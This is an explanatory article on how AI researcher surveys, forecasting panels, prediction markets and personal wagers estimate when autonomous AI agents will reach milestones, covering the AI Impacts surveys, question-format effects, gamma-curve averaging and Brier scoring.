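# Expert surveys and prediction markets on autonomous AI agent milestones

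## What is being forecast, and by what methods

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that works through many steps toward a goal a person gives it. It can write and run code, browse websites, send messages and try another approach when a step fails. Since 2016, AI researchers, forecasting panels, traders and individual bettors have estimated when such systems will finish whole tasks with no human help after the first instruction. In this literature, a milestone is a task or level of performance for which people forecast an achievement date.

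Three milestones serve as running examples: building a payment website, doing a remote job and running a business. The first comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when AI could take a set of specifications and build a site that handles payments, from the pages a customer sees to the secure payment link, "without more input from humans." The remote job is ongoing work that an employer now pays someone to do entirely through a computer. The business is a company that an AI runs, finding the customers and paying the bills without a person making the decisions.

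### Whole tasks, test scores and human-level AI

Many AI forecasts concern scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed grading method. Someone will probably publish the score being forecast. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes two benchmarks that forecasters often encounter. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check each fix. OSWorld has 369 small computer tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet from receipts. Computer science students took a median of about two minutes per task.

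The payment website contains dozens of problems of that size, and their solutions have to work together. A system that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake finishes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the failure rate, but it shows why a system can score well on a test and still finish few larger tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar point about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. A good score does not imply that AI can automate AI research, because RE-Bench tasks come with clear feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code.

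"Human-level AI", by contrast, is too broad a milestone because it covers every task at once. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI therefore arrives only when machines can do the last and hardest task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer to the remote job. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI could still do one bookkeeping job years before it met that standard in all the other occupations.

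### Five sources of forecasts

The best-known one-off surveys of researchers are those by AI Impacts, with editions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those with working addresses. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, which gave roughly 250 estimates per task. Respondents could take $50 or have it go to charity, and the payment didn't depend on the quality of their answers. The survey has no procedure for judging later which forecasts were right. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, personally judged the outcomes of the 2016 forecasts.

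Repeated panels survey the same people each time, so a shift in the answers mostly reflects changed minds rather than a changed sample. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

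LEAP settles its questions with published data where it can. Where no data exist, panelists estimate the true value on the closing date, and their estimate becomes the answer. The drawback is that forecasters must predict the panel's later opinion as well as the state of AI. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal argued that respondents had probably misread one question of this kind. The LEAP team changed how it described the result but maintained that its main findings stood.

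**One-year forecasting surveys** ask about the end of the coming year, so the results are known quickly. Binksmith and colleagues surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they did not represent the field as a whole. The organizers ranked forecasters by accuracy. Two questions had resolved by May 2025, and the organizers settled the rest after the year ended, except one that lapsed because OpenAI had dropped the risk category it depended on. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round.

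On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can register and enter a probability, and the site combines the entries and scores each person. On a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts on the outcome. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency and, like Metaculus, rewards participants with points and reputation. In both cases, the question's administrator settles it by applying rules written in advance.

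Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. The abstract of *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which covers the same comparison, reports a statistical tie between the two methods over a large, multi-year forecasting competition. However, small crowds of proven forecasters did better than larger, less select ones.

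In a **personal wager**, two people or small groups stake money on opposite answers. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of one in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome.

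### Distributions, medians and the two question formats

A careful forecaster usually considers a range of dates possible. For example, they might see some chance that AI builds the payment website within a year and a larger chance within two. A probability distribution over dates records all of these chances. It can be graphed as a curve of the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date, which never falls over time.

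In LEAP's AGI question from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because those dates are conditional, a forecaster who held exactly these views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), and would not reach an even chance until some years after 2050.

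"Median" has two meanings here, and reports of forecasts often don't distinguish them. A person's median date is the date by which that person thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have been reached. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when everyone's answers are sorted. If three people give median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2060, the group's median is 2030, and it would still be 2030 if the last person had said 2200.

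Grace and colleagues used another method, which gives extreme answers more weight. They took three points from each respondent and fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that starts at zero and rises toward 100%. Take a respondent who gives a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5 and 90% within 10. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 1.87 years passes almost exactly through those points:

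F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/1.87

The curve gives a probability even for years the respondent never mentioned, such as a 22% chance within 3 years. The researchers then averaged all respondents' curves. The headline figure is the date at which this average crosses 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent gave.

There are two ways to get the three points:

- In the **fixed-probabilities format** the researcher sets the probabilities and the respondent supplies the times: in how many years will the payment website be feasible with a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance?
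- In the **fixed-years format** the researcher sets the times and the respondent supplies the probabilities: how likely is it that the website will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years?

Surveys can ask for the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given year (the fixed-years format) or for the year by which that probability will reach a given level (the fixed-probabilities format). The fixed-years format tends to produce later dates, although someone with a settled distribution in mind would describe the same curve in both. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to each format and weighted the halves equally, because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

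### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules used to decide the outcome of a forecasting question, and applying them is called resolving the question. For the payment website milestone, the criteria would have to state who tests the site, what counts as secure, and whether an agent still counts as working alone if a human restarts it after it stalls.

The AI Impacts surveys ask whether a task is "feasible," meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore don't have to guess what companies will find worth building. But their answers are hard to check, because a task can be feasible even if nobody has done it. For this reason, Levermore counted a milestone as met only if a lab had publicly demonstrated it, and warned that this probably undercounts feasible milestones.

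Questions about benchmarks also need precise resolution rules. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, because it came from the best of five attempts. They accepted only single attempts, since a working engineer usually cannot see the tests that will grade a repair. Careful drafting does not prevent every resolution problem. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, meaning they close without an answer.

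### Reading prices and odds as probabilities

A prediction market might sell a contract that pays $1 if an AI holds a remote job by a certain date and nothing if it does not. People usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects an average payout of 40 cents per contract, so buying at 30 cents looks profitable and pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 20% sells, or buys the opposite contract at 70 cents. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

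A prediction market's price is a rough average of opinion, weighted toward traders with more money and more confidence. In a market with few traders, one large order can move the price. Prices can also mislead when the date is distant. Someone certain that no AI will be running a business in five years could pay 95 cents for a "no" contract and collect $1 at the end, a return of about 1% a year. Unless the platform pays interest on the stake, a savings account may well do better, so a "yes" price of 5 cents can persist even if hardly anyone expects an AI to be running a business by then.

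Traders on a play-money market read the price the same way, as the cost of a contract divided by its payout. They have less reason to research an answer than real-money traders do, and some will back an outcome for fun. But they lose no interest while waiting for a contract to resolve, and people who cannot or will not gamble can take part.

The stakes of a wager also imply a probability. A person who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even, on average, if the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which is about the economy rather than agents' work, one side bet $60,000 against the other's $240,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The break-even chance is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. If both sides care only about the money, the side betting on growth believes the chance is above 20% and the other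 side believes it is lower.

The same formula gives a break-even probability of 91% for Brundage and only 9% for Marcus. Marcus's figure reveals very little about what he believes, and both men warn readers against inferring his beliefs from the odds. Both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the outcome affects only the choice of charity. The combined forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance when 54 people had entered forecasts.

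### The Brier score

Once questions have resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An invented forecaster's record on the three running examples might look like this:

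| Milestone by the stated date | Forecast (p) | Outcome (o) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI builds the payment website | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| AI holds the remote job | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| AI runs the business | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.1325, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.044. Squaring penalizes a confident miss heavily. If an AI had run the business, the last squared gap would have been 0.9025 and the score 0.344.

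A perfect score is 0, which requires a forecast of 100% for every event that happened and 0% for every event that didn't. The worst possible score is 1. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of what happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%. Levermore adds that picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores about 0.33.

Squaring the error also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely would then expect a score of 0.68 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting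 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. However, Murphy and colleagues note that large rewards for the top few performers can still tempt people toward extreme forecasts.

Forecasters' scores can be compared only on the same questions. If one milestone in ten comes true, a forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 without distinguishing the milestones that will happen from those that won't. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. Bosse and colleagues note that many questions must resolve before a sound forecast of 70% can be told from a poor one of 60%.

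## Surveys of AI researchers: the tasks they were asked about and the dates they gave

The payment website milestone comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the survey since 2016 with nearly identical questions each time. The questions in early editions were mostly about skills, such as translating a text or winning at poker. In 2023 the organizers added seven projects that an AI would have to finish alone, and the dates researchers gave for these projects are the survey's main contribution to forecasts about agents.

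### The editions and their samples

The first edition, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It was small by later standards, with 259 responses to the question about HLMI and 97 to the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

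A partly overlapping team surveyed a similar population in 2019. They contacted 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 524 (about 20%) took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers and compares them with the 2016 answers. The 2019 survey is the only one of this population between the first two AI Impacts editions to cover such a wide range of capabilities with comparable questions.

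AI Impacts ran another survey in the summer of 2022, inviting a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Another survey team had the addresses of the other half. AI Impacts received replies from 738 people, 17% of those it invited, but only 73% of them finished the survey.

The 2023 edition added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The organizers found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they first tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes, and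 95% finished the survey.

Surveying more venues could by itself have changed the answers, so Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues. For all but two of the older tasks, the groups' 50% dates differed by less than 0.6 years. The exceptions were phone banking, at 1.3 years, and beating professional testers at every Atari game, at 4.5 years.

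AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of its survey in 2024, but a web search turned up no task dates from it, so the dates below are from the 2023 edition. Katja Grace, who leads the series, listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. On July 30, 2025, she wrote that they should be out soon, in reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a forum post asking for newer surveys.

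### Seven projects to finish alone

All seven new descriptions require the AI to work without further human input. The table gives each task's starting point, its end point and the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance that the task is feasible. Each date is based on about 250 estimates, with roughly 125 people answering in each of the two question formats.

| Project | What the AI receives | What it has to deliver | 50% date |
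|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website | A set of specifications | A site built from scratch that handles payments, including the front end, the back end and secure payment integration | By 2028 |
| Fine-tune a language model | A one-sentence description | An existing open-source model, downloaded and trained further until it scores better on a benchmark chosen in advance | By 2028 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | A one-sentence description | A repaired flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users | By 2033 |
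| Replicate a machine learning paper | A study from a leading conference | A replication that meets the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 |
| Wire a house | A one-sentence description, plus the information a human would get | Electrical wiring physically installed in a new home | 2040 |
| Run a study and write the paper | A one-sentence research question | A study that bears on the question and a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference | 2042 |
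| Solve an unsolved mathematics problem | A list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems | A solution to one of them | 2050 |

These dates are not equally precise. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues gave the last four as 12, 17, 19 and 27 years from 2023. For the website and the fine-tuning task, they reported only at least a 50% chance by 2028. They gave no figure for the security flaw, but its date must fall within ten years because the task is missing from their list of slower ones. A chart in the published version orders the milestones from earliest to latest and places the security flaw last among those expected within ten years, so 2033 is probably close to the actual forecast.

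The preprint gives two different counts of the tasks expected to take more than ten years. One sentence puts all but four of the 39 tasks within ten years, but the next paragraph lists six exceptions. Six is correct, and the version published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025 reads "all but six". Four of the six are projects new to the survey: replicating a paper, wiring a house, running a study and solving the mathematics problem. The other two come from the older part of the survey.

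The researchers expected a seven-year gap between AI replicating a study and AI doing an original one. In a replication, the AI is given a method and a result to aim for. For an original study it is given one sentence, and has to decide what experiment would answer it and then persuade reviewers that the answer is worth publishing. Respondents know this work well, since they were invited to the survey because they had published such papers. They have no comparable experience of house wiring. Their 2040 date for that task depends on robotics, electrical work and the layout of unfamiliar buildings, and most of them probably have professional knowledge of robotics at most.

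### The 32 older tasks

The remaining tasks were already in the 2022 edition, and most describe a skill. In the programming task, the AI has to write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. It gets a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of sorting. It doesn't have to choose a design, set up a server or connect to a bank. This task has the earliest date in the 2023 chart.

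Many of the other tasks compare an AI with a person at one well-defined activity, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room, folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee, or beating the best StarCraft 2 players in half of all games. Several reflect what was hard for AI in the mid-2010s. One requires an AI to beat the best Go players after playing no more practice games than they have. According to the task description, AlphaGo played roughly 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, a champion it beat, played about 50,000 in his career.

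A few older tasks come closer to whole pieces of work. One is writing a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. Another is proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals "routinely and autonomously", which includes thinking of the theorems. Respondents gave the theorem task a 50% date of 2045. The only other older task with a 50% date more than ten years after the survey was exploring a virtual world and writing down the equations that govern it, which they put at 2035.

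Thirty of the 32 older tasks had 50% dates within a decade, compared with three of the seven projects. This is probably partly because researchers considered finishing a project much harder than having the skills for it, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The organizers kept every item from 2016 on the older list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. The new list includes house wiring and a Millennium Prize problem, which would be hard under almost any rules about human help.

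In the phone banking task, an AI must serve customers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more than the humans would. This includes handling unusual requests, such as replacing a card or explaining part of the bank's website. The task's date in the 2023 chart is slightly later than the payment website's. Respondents apparently expected AI to be able to build a complete site from a specification before it could handle whatever callers might ask.

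Of the 39 tasks, phone banking is also the closest to the remote job among the running examples, although it covers only the calls and not an employee's other duties. A separate set of questions covered four whole occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In the chart, AI researcher comes after the unsolved mathematics problem, so its 50% date is later than 2050. The respondents therefore expected AI to produce a conference-quality paper years before it could do an AI researcher's whole job. That order is reasonable, since the job also includes choosing questions, supervising students and reviewing other people's work. The post-2050 date is harder to reconcile with the 2047 date for HLMI, which would include all of those tasks, and the 2116 date for FAOL is later still. None of the questions concerns running a business.

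### From three answers to one date

The researchers turn a few hundred answers about a task into one date by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. They first remove or correct answers that make no sense. Some respondents gave probabilities that fall over time, although an event cannot become less likely to have happened by a later date. Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers for this reason across all the timing questions in 2023. Some of these respondents may have thought they were dividing 100% among three periods, because other answers they gave added up to exactly 100. The researchers removed 117 of those too. If someone typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

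To fit a gamma curve, a computer adjusts the two numbers that define it, its shape and its scale, until the curve F comes as close as possible to the respondent's points. "Close" means that this sum is as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three times, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities the respondent gave for them. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points, but usually not three. In the earlier example, the answers of the respondent who gave a 50% chance at five years happened to fit the curve almost perfectly.

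Consider an invented respondent, Ana, who answers in the fixed-years format about replicating a machine learning paper. Ana gives a 35% chance within 10 years, 70% within 20 and 85% within 50. In other words, she thinks AI will probably manage it fairly soon, but she leaves a 15% chance that something holds it back for half a century. The best gamma curve for her is very close to one with shape 1 and scale 20 years, which has a simple formula:

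F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/20)

This curve gives probabilities of 39%, 63% and 92% at the three times. The squared differences from her answers add up to about 0.011. The curve reaches 50% after 14 years, or 2037 for someone answering in 2023, which is a reasonable interpretation of her first two answers. But it gives an 8% chance that the event takes more than 50 years, while her answer implied 15%.

The fit can be much worse for real respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found one who gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens because the fitting method squares differences in probability, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%. Near 99%, five points can separate a small doubt from virtual certainty. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with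 flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecasts hardly changed. The gamma curve therefore misrepresents what some individuals believe but has little effect on the survey's combined dates.

The averaging matters more. Suppose Ben is the earlier respondent, with a 50% chance at five years, and Carla is a skeptic whose curve is 1 − e^(−t/100), which reaches 50% only after 69 years. The average of the three curves looks like this:

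| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 50% | 5% | 26% |
| 12 | 45% | 95% | 11% | 51% |
| 20 | 63% | >99% | 18% | 60% |
| 50 | 92% | >99% | 39% | 77% |

The average crosses 50% just before year 12, although Ana, the middle person of the three, doesn't reach 50% until year 14. Ben pulls the average up because he is nearly certain by year 12, while Carla is skeptical but her probability can't go below zero. Later, Ben's probability can rise no further, and Carla's pulls the average down. After 50 years the average is 77%, while Ana is already above 90%.

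Averaging the survey responses gives different dates from taking the median. Among people asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the fixed-probabilities format, the median 50% date was 20 years away, while the group's averaged curve reaches 50% after 17 years. With both formats combined, the averaged HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, but does not reach 80% until 2110. Adamczewski compared averages with medians for HLMI, full automation of labor (FAOL) and the four occupations, and in every case the median curve started lower and ended higher. He used medians in his own summary, but had very low confidence that they were an improvement.

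Averaging the respondents' dates directly, though simpler, would let a few extreme answers overwhelm everyone else's. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, mostly because of respondents whose answers were recorded as 100 million years, while the median was 70 years. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of someone who answers "never", because that person adds almost nothing to the curve in any year of interest.

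Respondents also disagree more than a single date can show. Adamczewski looked at the raw answers about retail salespeople from respondents asked for a probability for 2043, and the middle half ranged from 30% to 90%. In the survey's charts, a bar around each date runs from the year when the average curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. These bars combine each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, so a wide bar might mean that everyone is unsure or that two confident groups expect opposite things. The bars are not margins of error, so a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of what researchers think on average without making the bars narrower.

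### Who replied and who did not

About 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not reply in 2023. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the published dates don't represent the field, a problem called participation bias. Even a moderate difference would matter. If respondents gave an average 50% chance that the payment website would be feasible by 2028, and everyone else would have said 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41.5%.

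A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. Results can still be biased at a typical response rate, so the organizers tried to prevent bias and then looked for signs of it.

The survey invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so someone with strong opinions about AI risk would have had little reason to treat it differently from any other survey. However, the emails named some of the organizers and linked to earlier editions, where recipients could find out more. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. There was little selection after that point. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions. The most frequently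 skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, still had a 90% answer rate.

The organizers also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The shortage of industry researchers is the most worrying of these gaps for forecasts about agents, because the survey questions are about what the best-resourced labs could build, and people who work at or near those labs are best placed to know.

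Such imbalances change the results only if the groups hold different views. For HLMI, most groups did not differ measurably. For example, citation count and years in the field had no significant effect on the forecast date. The main exception was geography, as respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. People in Asia were less likely to reply, so a representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

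People preoccupied with advanced AI might also have been more eager to take part. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, and 10.3% had thought that much about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts takes the second figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. If that is right, enthusiasts are too few to explain the results, though a tenth of the sample could still move an average by a year or two on tasks where opinions differ widely.

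Most of the checks concern HLMI or the chance of human extinction, which attracted most of the public criticism. Only the comparison of conferences reports differences for individual tasks, and it covers the older tasks but not the seven projects. The published results therefore don't show whether industry researchers, or people who build agents for a living, would have given a different date for the payment website.

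The second gap is harder to close, because matching people by employer, gender and citations cannot detect a difference of opinion between two otherwise similar researchers, only one of whom responded. In 2024 the organizers added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Tens of thousands received it and 12 responded, two of whom said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace has suggested a better test, which is to pay some of the invited researchers much more than $50, so that more of the reluctant ones take part, and see whether their answers differ.

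## How question wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one format for the whole survey, so a large difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups almost certainly comes from the wording. In 2023, the combined answers of the 837 people in the fixed-years format gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities format. That 17-year difference is larger than the effect of a year of AI progress, which brought the combined forecast forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions.

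### Asking for years or for probabilities

The difference is visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. The table gives the median answers that Adamczewski extracted from the 2023 data for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
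| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 50% chance of existing typically answered 20. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance only within 40. The other timing questions ask about 50 years, but someone accidentally wrote 40 into the HLMI question in an early edition, and the organizers kept it so that the editions would stay comparable.

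The same effect appeared in 2016. Respondents gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but only a 30% chance that it would arrive within 40 years. Levermore reports a similar gap for a narrower task, composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. The median respondent gave 10 years for a 50% chance in one question format, but a 27.5% chance within 10 years in the other. The organizers had also seen the pattern in earlier trials with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

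Question format has a less regular effect on forecasts for single tasks than for HLMI. Levermore compared the formats on ten of the 2016 tasks and found later forecasts in the fixed-years format for five, equal forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. The Top 40 song was among the five with later forecasts, but a nearly identical task, producing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, was among the two with earlier forecasts. There is no obvious reason for the format to affect the two songs in opposite ways, so some of the scatter is probably chance in a small survey. The 2023 edition had many more answers per task, and Grace and colleagues again found systematically later dates in the fixed-years format.

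Adamczewski illustrates the gap between the two groups with the job of retail salesperson. People asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of the people asked when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier, so the first group's median answer would have seemed markedly skeptical in the second.

None of these sources establishes why the formats produce different answers. Respondents may take hints from the numbers in the question. Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years suggests that the milestone could take 50, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that near-certainty will come at some point. Respondents may also be reluctant to enter extreme numbers. Someone who is sure that a task will be feasible within three years has to enter close to 100% in all three boxes of the fixed-years format. If they cautiously enter 80%, their forecast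 will look later than it is.

This matters particularly for the payment website, because its 50% date is only about five years after the survey. The earliest horizon in the fixed-years format is ten years, so for half of the respondents, the probability at five years has to be inferred from a fitted curve. Two gamma curves can both pass through 80% at ten years, yet one (shape 1) crosses 50% after 4.3 years and the other (shape 3) after 6.2 years. At the next horizon, 20 years, they give 96% and 99%. A respondent's answer of 96% or 99% at 20 years can therefore determine whether the website's 50% date falls before or after 2028.

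Some changes of wording have no measurable effect. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group how much society should prioritize AI safety research, after giving half of them an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The two halves' answers didn't differ. By contrast, Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Two ways of asking produced answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million, and the lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of some rare events. Question writers can't tell in advance which changes will matter, and Grace and colleagues treat the large effects as evidence that their own respondents' forecasts may be inaccurate.

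### All tasks or all occupations

The gap is even larger between the questions about HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation). The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or soon after. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the conflicting answers. The conflict is clearest in the fixed-years medians in the table above, which were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

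Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why the two dates differ. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is purely a framing effect, and at least one of the dates is badly wrong. For a third estimate, respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because individual research areas such as speech recognition could all reach human level while AI still couldn't do much of the world's work.

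"Framing effect" is also more of a label than an explanation, and the two questions differ in ways that might account for the gap.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse. This difference is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between the two forecasts, because the gap is so large. By 2051 the averaged HLMI curve is above 50%, while the FAOL curve, in Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, reaches only 20%. For disruption alone to explain that, it would have to prevent or delay automation in about 60% of the cases where AI would otherwise have succeeded by then (1 − 20/50). Respondents would have to think a major disruption to science was more likely than not within three decades.

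**Physical work.** In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested, based on testing the questions, that people might picture manual work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The survey contains a partial test of this, because everyone in the FAOL group also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these are not manual occupations. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by about 2035. Difficulty with physical work therefore doesn't seem to be why respondents put FAOL in the next century.

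The preprint also raised the possibility that respondents predicted when workers would actually be replaced, rather than when it would be technically possible to replace them. Both definitions include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but the phrase "full automation of labor" may still make people picture workplaces without workers. If respondents had read the questions about single occupations this way, they would have been predicting that machines would take over all truck driving within about 12 years, which seems too fast if the forecast allows for regulation and replacing vehicles. Some respondents may have made this mistake only for FAOL. The version published in 2025 no longer mentions adoption or physical work among the possible causes.

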